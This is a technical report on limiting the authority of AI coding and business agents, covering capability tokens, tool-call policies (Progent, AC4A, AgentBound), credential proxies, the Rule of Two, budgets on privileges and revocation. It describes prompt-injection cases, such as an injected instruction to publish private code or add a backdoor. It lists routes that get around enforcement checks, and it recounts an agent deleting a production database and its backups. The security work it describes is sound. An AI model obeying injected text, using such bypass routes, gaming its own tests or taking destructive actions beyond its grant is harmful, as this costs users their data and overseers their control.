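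The code server is the right place to enforce the capability's ban on rewriting earlier commits, because it receives the whole push and can compare the old and new commits at the moment of the update. However, it has no information about the task, so it will accept a push caused by an injected instruction as long as the token and branch are correct.

| Enforcement point | What it can block | What it misses | What happens if it fails |
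|---|---|---|---|
| **Harness** | a tool call that names the wrong branch | pushes by programs the agent starts | the call goes on to the later checks |
| **Credential proxy** | use of the token on another repository | the branch, if it checks only the address | if it stops, the push has no token; if its rules are too broad, the wrong requests get one |
| **Operating system** | reading key files, connecting directly | the difference between a push and a download | programs can use everything the account can reach |
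| **Network exit** | connections to other servers | the contents of encrypted traffic | the agent can send code anywhere |
| **Code server** | pushes to protected branches, rewritten commits | the reason for the push | there is no later check |

Silverlock recommends building the harness and network checks so that they fail independently. The network policy should still apply to a request that exploits a bug in the harness, and a mistake in the network settings shouldn't give the agent another tool. Both checks depend on the service that supplies the task's current limits, so both should refuse requests if that service stops responding.

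### Executing the request that was checked

Suppose the harness approves the command "git push origin HEAD". Git looks up the server address for "origin" in the checkout's configuration file, and "HEAD" refers to whatever branch or commit is checked out when the command runs. A background process could change either one after the check, so the harness could push commits it hadn't approved or send them to a different server.

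In Silverlock's design, the adapter (the code that turns a tool call into a request to a service) builds the complete request, including the operation, the resource, the recipient and every argument that affects the request's scope. The access engine then checks this request, and the adapter sends it unchanged. For the payments push, the request would contain the server's full address, the full branch name and the commit identifier. Zhou and Zhang describe ZTAC, a system that identifies the object a request refers to before authorising the request, then checks at the moment of use that the operation reaches that object.

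Proof that a request came from the right sender doesn't solve this problem. As Silverlock points out, a DPoP proof covers a request's method and address but not its body, query parameters or tool arguments. The same proof would therefore be valid for a push to "main".

### How a correct policy gets lost in translation

Zhou and Zhang give an example in which a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system correctly records the approved content and recipient, but then issues a credential that grants general permission to send mail. If the agent tries to send something else to Bob, the mail service correctly verifies the credential and delivers the message, because the credential doesn't include the limits the user approved.

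To rule this out, the controls have to satisfy

$$\alpha(\mathcal{E}(M(P))) \subseteq [\![P]\!]$$

Here $P$ is the approved policy and $M(P)$ is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. $\mathcal{E}(M(P))$ is every effect those controls allow, $\alpha$ translates the effects into the policy's terms, and $[\![P]\!]$ is everything the policy permits. The condition means that every effect the controls allow must be one the user approved. The mail system fails this test even if the agent never writes to Bob, because the controls would let it. The controls don't have to allow everything the policy permits. If they sometimes block mail to Alice, they create some work for the user but don't exceed the policy.

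The payments push can fail in the same way. If the code server's tokens cover whole repositories, a token for pushing to "fix-rounding" also works for "main". A branch rule on the code server prevents this for every push, whereas a check in the harness prevents it only for pushes made through the harness.

Some effects of a call happen after it finishes. On many code servers, a push automatically starts a build job that runs the pushed code with the build service's own credentials. In the payments case, the owner of the build servers had refused to let the agent run jobs there. If the agent's push starts one anyway, the controls don't fully enforce the policy.

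Zhou and Zhang propose describing such effects in an "effect contract" for each tool. The contract would list the resources the tool may access, the data it may send, who may receive it and what the tool may change. Omitting an effect from the contract would let unauthorised behaviour through, and listing one the tool can't produce would block permitted work. Contracts also need updating when a tool changes, even if its name and arguments stay the same.

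A program can verify the condition only if the policy and contracts use a sufficiently simple formal language, the translation includes every possible effect of a call whose exact effect is uncertain, and nothing bypasses the controls.

### Checking tool calls and their arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks every tool call against a set of rules before the call runs. One rule might allow the push tool only when the branch is "fix-rounding". Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. When it blocks a call, Progent by default sends the agent an explanation so that the agent can try something else.

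A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and may propose changes after a tool returns new information. Ordinary code then decides whether a change can take effect without approval. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, the new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

Progent checks this with an SMT solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, so the check covers all possible arguments instead of a sample. A change that would allow any new call needs approval. In the AgentDojo tests, 6 percent of updates needed approval.

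Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on ASB, another public benchmark, which has ten agent scenarios. GPT-4o both ran the agents and wrote the policies. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on ASB. The researchers report that agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. They don't report how much delay Progent adds, but it must add some because it calls a language model to write and update policies.

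Checking the arguments of tool calls matters a great deal. On AgentDojo, a simpler defence that only removed tools the task didn't seem to need blocked more legitimate work than Progent and let more attacks succeed. It could only allow an email tool completely or remove it.

In the main tests, Progent automatically approved every request for wider permissions, to imitate a careless user. The solver's check therefore never prevented a policy from widening, and the low attack rates came from the policies the model wrote. Even the first policy, with no updates, cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5 percent. The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every widening, although that test assumed a reviewer alert to security risks.

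*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* objects that Progent depends on a language model to filter out malicious instructions when it updates the policy. The solver partly addresses this problem because a deceived model can't widen the policy without the user's approval, but it doesn't protect a user who approves everything. When Shi and colleagues tested three kinds of attack designed to manipulate the updates, again with automatic approval, the attack success rate rose only slightly.

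Progent also helped models that were already fairly resistant. The attack success rate fell from 6.8 to 0.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 4.8 to 0.3 percent for Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may differ for current ones.

Progent can't stop an attack that uses only tool calls the task needs. Its coverage also depends on how a company installs it. Proxy mode requires no changes to the agent's code but can't check tools built into the agent, which could include the payments agent's shell. Library mode covers built-in tools but requires a few code changes.

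### Mapping calls to resources

A rule about the push tool doesn't apply if the agent changes the same branch through the code server's website. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to resources instead of tools, so one permission covers both routes.

Each application supplies a function that takes a call and its arguments and returns the permissions the call needs. For example, a request for calendar events from 1 to 31 January 2024 needs permission to read the calendar for January 2024. In the payments case, a push would need permission to write to "fix-rounding" in the payments repository. AC4A allows a call only if the user has granted all the permissions it needs. When an agent uses a web browser, AC4A covers up the parts of the page that need permissions the agent lacks.

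All this depends on an accurate mapping. If the calendar's function reports that a call needs only January when the call also reads the first half of February, AC4A will allow it. The paper's sample function shows how easily such mistakes can happen. It infers the type of action from words such as "create" and "update" in the call's name and treats everything else as reading, so a call named "delete_event" would need only read permission.

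Sharma and Grossman suggest requiring broad permissions for calls without a mapping, so that AC4A blocks them by default. But parts of a web page without a mapping stay visible by default, because mapping thousands of elements would be impractical. If the code server's website changed its "Merge" button, an outdated mapping might no longer cover it.

The researchers demonstrated AC4A with GPT-5.4-mini on a game of tic-tac-toe with a protected history and on a flight booking that involved Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. When the agent had permission only to read the June calendar, it couldn't read July or add an event in June. These cases show that the method can enforce the same permission on both calls and web pages. The researchers didn't measure attack rates, task success or delay.

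### Confining the tool server

A harmless-looking tool call can reach a harmful program. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a fake Google Maps server that contacts an address hidden in its code rather than Google's. The call's name and arguments are normal, so checking them wouldn't reveal the problem.

AgentBound runs each tool server in a container. A manifest file lists the kinds of access the server needs, such as reading files or using the network, and the user then approves specific folders and addresses. The container blocks everything else. The fake map server can still contact Google, but not the hidden address.

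Bühler and colleagues tested 14 malicious servers from two public collections. They report that AgentBound stopped the attacks from eight servers and some of those from a ninth. The other five stayed within the permitted access or didn't target files, the network or other system resources. For example, a server for telling the time had an instruction in its description for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with a different tool. That tool had permission to make transfers, so AgentBound didn't block them.

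A company also needs correct manifests. The researchers had GPT-5 mini draft five for each of 296 popular servers, and GPT-5 merge each set into one. They sent 96 of the results to the servers' developers, but 74 percent of the requests got no reply. The reported accuracy of 80.9 percent is based on 17 acceptances and 4 rejections. Two of the researchers also wrote their own manifests for 48 servers, and the generated manifests matched 28 of them exactly. The other 20 had 29 differences, 23 of which were permissions missing from the generated manifests. Such omissions can stop a server from working, but they don't give it extra access.

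Starting a server in AgentBound took between 89 and 433 milliseconds longer than starting it normally. After that, each operation took an average of 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on Linux. Bühler and colleagues didn't measure whether agents completed as many tasks with AgentBound as without it.

AgentBound's network controls have two gaps. AgentBound looks up the IP addresses of the approved sites when it starts and allows traffic to those addresses. If an approved site shares its address with other sites, the server can reach those too. AgentBound also installs the server's software before it restricts the network, so a malicious installation script could run while the connection is still open. AgentBound confines only servers that run on the user's machine. Silverlock notes that a remote server has its own access to other services and needs its own controls.

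| | Progent | AC4A | AgentBound |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it limits** | tool names and arguments | resources behind calls and web pages | files, network and other access of tool servers |
| **Main test** | AgentDojo and ASB | two case studies | 14 public malicious servers |
| **Models** | GPT-4o in the main tests | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, for manifests only |
| **Security result** | successful attacks fell to 1.0% and 3.9% | blocked the chosen unauthorised actions | stopped eight servers' attacks and part of a ninth's |
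| **Task success** | about the same as without it | not measured | not measured |
| **Added delay** | not reported | not reported | 89–433 ms at start, then under 1 ms per operation |

The three systems could work together on the payments task. Progent could check the branch in the push call, AC4A could apply the same limit on the website, and AgentBound could confine the local program that carries out the push. None of these tests shows how well the combination would work.

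### Keeping the secret from the agent

All three systems limit what an agent can do with its access. A credential proxy prevents the agent from copying the secret that grants that access. Help Net Security's *Nono* describes an open-source tool that does this by giving each tool call a "phantom" credential in place of the real one.

If the payments agent used Nono, its push tool would send the request with the phantom credential. A proxy outside the sandbox would fetch the real token from secure storage, such as the operating system's keychain, and add it only to requests for the approved service. According to Nono's source code, the proxy can insert a secret into a request's headers, URL or login details. The call's authority would end when the call finished.

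The operating system has to keep the agent away from the proxy's secrets. The fnox project warns that a process running under the user's account can ignore the proxy settings, read fnox's configuration or request the secret from fnox. Infisical, which makes a similar proxy, therefore puts the agent in a sandbox that blocks access to the proxy's files and the user's saved credentials, and allows network access only through the proxy. Nono uses Linux and macOS kernel features to impose such restrictions, which the agent can't then remove.

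Docker's *Manage credentials* describes an option that can undo the protection by sending the real OAuth token into the sandbox. Docker's proxy doesn't add stored credentials to ordinary HTTP requests, but it doesn't remove credentials that the program supplies itself. If the payments agent found a saved password in the checkout, it could still send that password in an ordinary HTTP request.

Even a proxy that never leaks the token can't stop the agent from misusing access it properly has. Suppose an attacker uses injected text to get the payments agent to add a backdoor to its fix and push it to "fix-rounding". The proxy adds the token because the request goes to the right server, repository and branch. The backdoor is now in the branch even though the attacker can't steal the token, so the pull request still needs a careful reviewer.

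The risk is greater if the proxy checks only the server's domain and holds the developer's own key instead of the narrow push token. The agent could then use that key on all 50 repositories without reading it.

### Paths that bypass the checks

An enforcement point can block only the requests that reach it. Before the payments agent starts work, the company should check for these other routes:

| Path | How it could bypass a check | What to do |
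|---|---|---|
| **Programs the agent starts** | a test script makes its own push | keep credentials out of the workspace and restrict its network access |
| **Built-in tools** | the agent's shell doesn't go through the tool proxy | check calls inside the harness or turn the tool off |
| **Leftover credentials** | Git finds the developer's key or a saved login | remove them and block access to credential stores |
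| **Direct connections** | a program ignores the proxy settings | let traffic leave only through the proxy |
| **Other protocols** | Git pushes over SSH instead of HTTPS | block protocols the proxy doesn't check |
| **Other interfaces** | the agent merges through a logged-in website | apply the same limit to the website and the tool |
| **Unmapped calls** | the system treats a new "delete" call as reading | refuse calls it doesn't recognise |
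| **Remote tool servers** | a hosted tool uses its own, broader credential | limit that credential as well |
| **Automatic reactions** | a push starts a build job with other secrets | require approval before building an agent's branch |
| **Set-up steps** | an installation script runs before the network limits apply | install from a checked image or apply the limits first |

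## Renewing, widening and withdrawing authority

The payments agent's push token expires at 10:50 and its task must end by 11:00, which is enough time if the fix goes to plan. But the tests might run for an hour, the fault might be in another repository, or the developer might change her mind just after the agent sends its push. The company therefore needs rules for renewing, widening and withdrawing the agent's authority.

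### How long a credential should last

A 90-day credential lasts 4,320 times as long as a 30-minute one. The difference matters most once the task is over. Silverlock points out that long-lived credentials outlast the work they were for and stay in memory, logs or environment variables, where an attacker can find and reuse them.

A short lifetime gives much less protection against an agent that misuses a credential while it is working. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment (a copy of the system for testing) when it misused a root API token. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* adds that the cloud provider let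 the same API call wipe the backups. Both accounts rely on the company's founder. The deletion took nine seconds, so even a token limited to 30 minutes would have left ample time for it. Withholding permission to delete the database would have prevented the loss, whatever the token's lifetime.

Very short lifetimes cause failures of their own. Suppose a task takes two hours and the harness renews each token halfway through its life:

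| Token lifetime | Tokens issued | Longest issuer outage the task is sure to survive | Longest a copied token works |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5 minutes** | 48 | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| **30 minutes** | 8 | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| **2 hours** | 2 | any outage after the start | 2 hours |

With 5-minute tokens, a brief fault in the issuer (the service that creates tokens) can stop every agent in the company. Using DPoP to tie the token to the harness's key makes a longer lifetime less risky. The service the agent is accessing may also limit the choice of lifetime. Parkinson and colleagues note that GitHub can issue tokens restricted to named repositories and permissions, but these last an hour. To end access sooner, the company must revoke the token early or have a proxy stop using it.

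Automatic renewal can cancel out the benefit of a short lifetime. If the harness renews a 30-minute token without checking anything, an attacker who controls the agent keeps access for as long as the harness runs. In Silverlock's design, each renewal checks the original ceiling and any capabilities the task has lost since it began. Renewal can't restore those capabilities or extend the task's maximum lifetime. For the payments task, renewals stop at 11:00 even if the tests are still running.

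A task waiting overnight for a reviewer doesn't need a live token. The harness can save the work, let the token expire and request another in the morning. It should then recheck the approval as well as the token, because a changed contact or a withdrawn approval can invalidate a queued message, as Zhou and Zhang point out.

### Asking a person for more

Many coding agents ask the user to approve each action that goes beyond their standing permissions. Parkinson and colleagues doubt that this works, citing Anthropic's report that users approved 93 percent of a coding agent's permission prompts. The figure comes from *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post of 25 March 2026, which doesn't give the number of users or prompts, the period covered, or a breakdown by type of action.

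Users rarely refused, but the 93 percent approval rate doesn't show that they had stopped reading or that they approved anything dangerous. A careful user would approve the same share if 93 of every 100 prompts were for harmless commands.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provided better evidence in August. It reports that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code showed them. It also describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work and a research vendor replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

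The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest. Even so, the results are much stronger evidence of approval fatigue than the 93 percent figure, because they measure responses to requests that people should have refused.

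Claude Code's "auto mode" sends most of these decisions to a separate classifier model, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the commands from the experiment. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what a user wanted, it missed 17 percent, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a vague request as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history.

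Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, reported these results itself and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production. A classifier with these error rates can reduce prompts for actions within the ceiling, but it shouldn't decide whether to raise the ceiling.

A company can ask for a person's approval at three different points:

| Approval | What the person decides | Main weakness | Payments example |
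|---|---|---|---|
| **Each action** | whether this call may run | attention falls as prompts accumulate | approve every command in the test run |
| **The whole ceiling** | the most the task may do | unused authority stays available throughout | approve the repository, registry, branch and pull request at 10:00 |
| **A new task** | whether to allow work outside the old ceiling | the agent has to start again elsewhere | authorise a separate fix to a shared currency library |

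Silverlock combines them. The task template sets the ceiling, and most actions within it run without a prompt. A person approves only the high-risk actions that the policy specifies, and each approval fixes the resource, scope and lifetime. Any action above the ceiling needs a new task in a clean environment. If the rounding fault is in the shared library, the payments agent can report that, but it can't get write access to the library, however often it asks.

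Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval when several tool calls carry out one decision. Opening a pull request might take separate calls to create it, write its description and assign a reviewer. One approval could cover all three, as long as it names the repository and both branches.

### Elastic least privilege

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed letting an agent obtain extra authority without a prompt, but charging it for what it holds. They call this elastic least privilege. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions, and its owner sets a ceiling on what it can add. (The paper calls this ceiling an "envelope" and uses "ceiling" for forbidden combinations of permissions.)

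Each added permission has a weight of 1 for reading, 3 for writing or 9 for administration. Its time limit is 60 minutes divided by its weight, so the agent can hold read access for 60 minutes and write access for 20. The agent can give a permission back early to save money. Otherwise, a program outside the model withdraws it when the time limit is reached. If the budget runs out, that program withdraws all the added permissions, returning the agent to its baseline.

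The price rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. In the paper's example, the combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change something or communicate externally. If $\phi$ is the fraction of these properties already present in the session, the cost per minute is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{1-\phi}\sum_g h_g w_g$$

where $w_g$ is the weight of added permission $g$, and $h_g$ is a surcharge that starts at 1 and grows with recent requests. One property out of three multiplies the cost by 1.5, and two multiply it by 3. The system refuses a request that would complete the combination, whatever the budget.

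In the worked example, the budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. The agent's baseline lets it read public issues, which count as untrusted input. At minute 40, its user asks it to fix a failing build in a public repository:

| Minutes | Added access | Cost per minute | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **40–46** | read the code | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 9 |
| **46–52** | read and write | 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3) ≈ 14 | 84 |

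The multiplier doubles at minute 46 because writing to a public repository uses an external channel. The factor of 1.22 is the surcharge for a second request six minutes after the first. The agent returns both permissions at minute 52, having spent 93 units. If it had taken both at the start and held them for 20 minutes, it would have spent 240.

Later, the agent summarises issues in another public repository, one of which contains an injected instruction to collect and publish the user's private code. From minute 92, the agent requests read access to one private repository a minute. By the eighth request, it is using 49.3 units of its budget a minute, up from 3.5. The system refuses a ninth because the remaining budget would then last less than ten minutes, and it sends the owner one request covering this and later repositories. The budget runs out just after minute 110, and the agent loses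 all eight permissions.

The agent also tries to open a public pull request at minute 96. The system refuses because the request would complete the forbidden combination, and this refusal stops the agent from publishing the code. The budget only limits how many private repositories the agent can read and for how long, and the agent still gets access to eight. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend forbidding any authority whose misuse can't be undone, or requiring approval for each use.

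All these numbers come from a short simulation, with settings that Parkinson and colleagues chose to make the behaviour visible. They haven't tested whether a model would take the prices into account. The experiment with privilege labels by Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues gives some reason for doubt, because the labels mainly delayed most models' switch to a more powerful tool. The limits apply however the model behaves, but only if every route to a resource goes through the issuer. An attacker could also block legitimate work by getting the agent to waste its budget.

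### Removing authority after a sensitive read

Parkinson and colleagues took their forbidden combination from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a design rule for limiting the damage from prompt injection. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces the wording. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
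- it can change state or communicate externally

Meta's example is an email assistant that reads messages from anyone, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. Because it has all three properties, a stranger's message could direct it to send private mail to an attacker. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

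The payments agent also has all three. It reads packages written by strangers, works on private code and pushes to a server. A person who reviews the pull request can stop the merge, but the agent has already pushed the code by then. To follow the rule, the company could have a person approve the push, or give the agent only packages and issue text that someone has already checked.

Withdrawing read access afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because the data is still in the model's context. Parkinson and colleagues therefore keep each property attached to the session until the system discards that context. In their example, the agent tries again to open a public pull request at minute 125, about 15 minutes after losing access to the private repositories, and the system still refuses.

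The rule doesn't cover ordinary mistakes. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task. Such a mistake requires only access to a sensitive system and the ability to change it, and the rule allows an agent to have both. Evoke Security (2025), a vendor, calls some of the rule's logic faulty and quotes Meta's caveat that the rule isn't a "finish line".

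Silverlock's Trust Ratchet removes capabilities during the task itself. It is what withdrew the finance agent's support tool before an injected instruction could use it to send out the account history. The policy states in advance that fetching the settlement report will end the agent's access to the payment processor and its support desk. The change happens in this order:

1. The harness receives the report but keeps it out of the model's context.
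2. A central store records the task's new, restricted state.
3. Each enforcement point adopts the new state and clears any saved decisions. The harness cancels or finishes work begun under the old state, and the network gateway closes or rechecks open connections.
4. The harness gives the report to the model only after every enforcement point has confirmed the change. If one doesn't respond, the model never receives the report.

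If the harness released the report first, a parallel call could send the data out before the restriction took effect. The agent can still post its summary, but only to one channel and in a form with fixed fields for status and totals, so there is no free-text field where it could hide the account history.

Nobody can restore the lost capabilities during the task. Work that needs them has to start as a new task. Protected data that enters the new task keeps its restrictions unless an authorised step lowers the data's classification.

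This can interfere with legitimate work. Suppose the payments test log contains customer records, and reading it ends access to the package registry. The agent then has to download every package it needs before opening the log, and it can't finish if it later finds one missing. Silverlock accepts that broad rules will block harmless actions, but doesn't measure how often.

### When a change should suspend the grant

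The Trust Ratchet responds to events that the company has declared in advance, mainly sensitive reads. But a decision to trust an agent can also become outdated because the agent itself changes. Zhang and Zhang give the example of a coding agent with permission to diagnose a test failure. It might save untrusted tool output as a rule for later use, or replace its local test routine with one that uses the network. Its credentials would still be valid, although the user approved an agent without that rule or routine. Zhang and Zhang use the term "authorisation continuity" for the question of whether the old grant still applies.

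In their model, the grant fixes a ceiling $C$ and a list $\mathcal{M}$ of the kinds of change it can survive. If $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_t$ are the changes since the grant, the system checks

$$\lambda_i \in \mathcal{M} \ \text{for every } i, \qquad P_t = P_t^{\mathrm{prop}} \cap C$$

where $P_t^{\mathrm{prop}}$ is the authority proposed for the agent at time $t$ and $P_t$ is what it gets. If any change isn't on the list, the system suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action is within the ceiling. If every change is on the list, the agent's authority can shrink freely, but it can grow only with the kind of evidence that the grant specifies.

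Zhang and Zhang sort the relevant changes into six overlapping classes. In the payments task, they might look like this:

| Class | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| **Control state** | the harness switches to another model | continue only if the grant allows such a switch |
| **Capability** | the test tool starts sending results to a remote service | recalculate what the agent can reach, then reduce it or ask for a new grant |
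| **Delegation** | the agent starts a sub-agent | give the sub-agent less authority, for its subtask only |
| **Task phase** | testing ends and pushing begins | activate the push capability only now |
| **Trust context** | text from a package becomes a saved memory | record its source and review it before high-impact actions |
| **Enforcement** | someone turns off the sandbox or logging | refuse further actions until someone with higher authority resolves it |

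The agent's model, harness and tools stay the same when it moves from testing to pushing, so a system that checks only the list of tools would not detect the change of phase. The payments harness handles this by waiting until the fix is ready at 10:30 to request the push capability.

A good record may not be enough reason to give an agent more authority. Suppose the payments agent has passed every test for an hour, and the company is considering letting it push more often. The agent can edit those tests, and its record doesn't show that it would resist the next injection. An attacker who controls the agent could also have it behave well until it gained the access the attacker wanted.

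Zhang and Zhang conclude that this evidence can determine how much of the authority under the ceiling is active but must never raise the ceiling. If the agent can produce all the evidence required for each increase, it can eventually obtain everything the ceiling allows, so the company should judge the risk by the ceiling rather than by what the agent currently holds. To keep the most dangerous permissions out of reach, the company has to make them depend on something the agent can't produce, such as a person's signature or an independent evaluation.

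Authority also tends to accumulate, because the harness can keep using a test the agent once passed to justify the same access. Zhang and Zhang suggest dropping any permission the agent hasn't used for a set number of steps or since the last phase began. This reduces the damage from ordinary mistakes, but an attacker could earn the permission again in the same way.

Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent's effects stay within the ceiling if every protected action goes through a monitor that the agent can't change, and the monitor never underestimates an action's effects. They haven't measured how often real agents change in these ways or how many suspensions the scheme would cause. The list of permitted changes is hard to write, because if it is too short, routine updates will stop the work and bring back frequent prompts, and if it is too long, the old grant will stay in force after almost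 any change.

### Revoking before, during and after an action

Suppose the developer revokes the payments agent's authority at 10:43. As Zhou and Zhang explain, the effect depends on how far each action has progressed:

| State of the push at 10:43 | Effect of revocation | What the company still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Not sent** | the code server refuses it once it has notice | make sure sub-agents lose access too |
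| **Sent, no reply yet** | it blocks a retry | cancel the push if possible, and check whether it went through |
| **Completed** | none on the push itself | reverse the commit and stop any build it started |

Even an unused capability may keep working for a short time after it is revoked. Parkinson and colleagues note that notice of a revocation takes time to spread and that services may store earlier decisions. If the code server checks only the token's signature and expiry time, it never receives the notice, and the push token works until 10:50. The expiry time is then the only limit on the delay, which is another reason to keep lifetimes short.

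Revoking an agent's authority also has to revoke any authority it delegated. If the payments agent loses its authority, the sub-agent writing the extra test should lose what it received from the payments agent. But a sub-agent may also be working on another task. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that lets a shared agent keep its access while at least one independent chain of authorisation is still valid.

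Revocation is hardest to handle when an action's outcome is unknown. Suppose the developer approves the purchase of one data set. Sub-agent A orders it, the request times out, and the developer then revokes A's permission to buy it. A can't try again, but the seller may already have completed the order. The harness should keep a record of the order's identifier, the grant that authorised it and its unknown outcome. The purchase also stays reserved in the shared ledger.

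The next step depends on what the seller supports. If the seller reports order status, the harness can check whether the purchase went through. If the seller allows cancellation, the harness can try to cancel an order that is still pending. Duplicate detection doesn't help, because A no longer has permission to retry. If the seller offers neither status reports nor cancellation, a person may have to check the invoice.

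After a timeout, conventional software usually resends the same request with the same identifier. An agent may instead change the order, split it in two or buy from another seller, and the first seller's duplicate detection won't catch any of these. The harness should therefore block every further purchase under the same approval until it knows whether the first one went through.

If the order did go through, the company may be able to get a refund. Zhou and Zhang point out that no such remedy exists for a disclosure. The company can replace a password that the agent sent to the wrong recipient, but it can't recall customer records or source code.

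## How role-based access control compares

The company in the payments example probably already uses roles to decide who may merge code or read the production database. Adding a role for agents would take less work than issuing capabilities for every task. Whether it would protect the company equally well depends on how many roles the company needs and how each request gets its permission.

### Users, roles and sessions

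*Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) describes a role as a set of transactions that a user may perform within an organisation. A transaction is a program plus the data it works on, so a role can be more specific than "read" or "write". In the paper's banking example, a teller records deposits and an accounting supervisor makes corrections. Both need to read and write the same files, but they run different programs.

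Ferraiolo and Kuhn set three rules. A user needs an active role to run any transaction, the user must be authorised for that role, and the role must be authorised for the transaction:

$$\mathrm{exec}(s,t) \Rightarrow AR(s) \neq \emptyset, \qquad AR(s) \subseteq RA(s), \qquad \mathrm{exec}(s,t) \Rightarrow t \in TA(AR(s))$$

Here $\mathrm{exec}(s,t)$ means that user $s$ can run transaction $t$, $AR(s)$ is the user's active role, $RA(s)$ is the set of roles the user may take, and $TA$ gives the transactions each role allows. Users can't pass on their permissions, so a doctor who may prescribe medicine can't give that permission to a nurse. The holder of a capability, by contrast, can often delegate it.

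Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, add sessions. An administrator keeps one list that assigns permissions to roles and another that assigns users to roles. A user who starts a session activates some or all of her roles, and the session gets every permission that any of them carries:

$$\mathrm{perms}(s) = \bigcup_{r \in \mathrm{roles}(s)} \{p \mid (p,r) \in PA\}$$

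In this formula, $s$ is a session and $PA$ is the list of permissions and roles. A developer who also administers the build servers can leave her administrator role inactive while she writes code. Sandhu and colleagues treat users as people for simplicity, but they note that a user could also be an autonomous agent.

Roles can form a hierarchy. A project supervisor, for example, can inherit the permissions of both programmers and test engineers. Roles can also enforce separation of duties, which stops one person from completing a sensitive process alone. Static separation prevents anyone who can start payments from also holding the role that authorises them. Dynamic separation lets a person hold both roles but stops her from authorising a payment she started, so the system has to check her identity as well as her role.

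### The case for existing roles

Roles save the most work when people join, leave or change jobs. The administrator gives a new developer an existing role and removes it when she leaves. Sandhu and colleagues cite a study of 28 organisations by NIST, the US standards institute, which found that a role's permissions change slowly compared with its membership. Assigning someone to a role also takes less technical skill than choosing individual permissions.

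Roles also make access easier to review. Sandhu and colleagues compare them with Unix groups, where listing a group's members is simple but finding everything the group can open generally means searching the whole file system. A role's members and permissions should be about equally easy to list, so an auditor could find out who may merge into payments and what else those people may do.

Companies also already have software for role-based access control. NIST, whose researchers helped develop the model, says it became an American industry standard in 2004. According to an archived NIST page, *Role Based Access Control (RBAC)*, it is the predominant model for advanced access control because it reduces the cost of administration.

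Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports on 2026 guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They advise companies to use their existing role-based or attribute-based system to limit each of an agent's queries to what its user may see, and to filter the results before the model receives them. An agent shouldn't be able to open a record that its user can't open through the normal application.

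Role-based access control suits some agents well. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, describes an agent that sorts support tickets and needs to read the queue and change only routing and labels. That job is the same every day, so one small role could cover it for months, and separate capabilities for each ticket would add little.

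Role-based access control is harder to fit to the payments agent, because limiting the agent to what the developer may see would still give it access to all 50 repositories. Rittenhouse and Johnson don't rely on the user's role alone, either. They say the most critical design pattern for securing agents is to refuse every tool call unless a policy allows it.

### A thousand roles

The company could create narrower roles. If it uses agents for 20 types of task in each of 50 repositories, it would need 1,000 roles to cover every combination, plus another 20 for each new repository. Sandhu and colleagues say that large systems can have hundreds or thousands of roles, but they call managing that many "a formidable task". Even with all these roles, the one for fixing tests in payments wouldn't limit the agent to a specific branch or end its access at 11:00.

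Splitting the roles into 20 for tasks and 50 for repositories would reduce the total to 70, but it would give the agent too much access. The "fix tests" role would have to allow pushes to any repository, and the "payments" role would have to allow any operation on payments. Because a session gets the permissions of all its active roles, an agent with both could push to all 50 repositories and merge into payments, even though the task needs only the permissions the two roles share.

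Role parameters solve this by letting the administrator write one "fix tests" role with the repository and branch left blank. The system fills them in when it assigns the role to a task.

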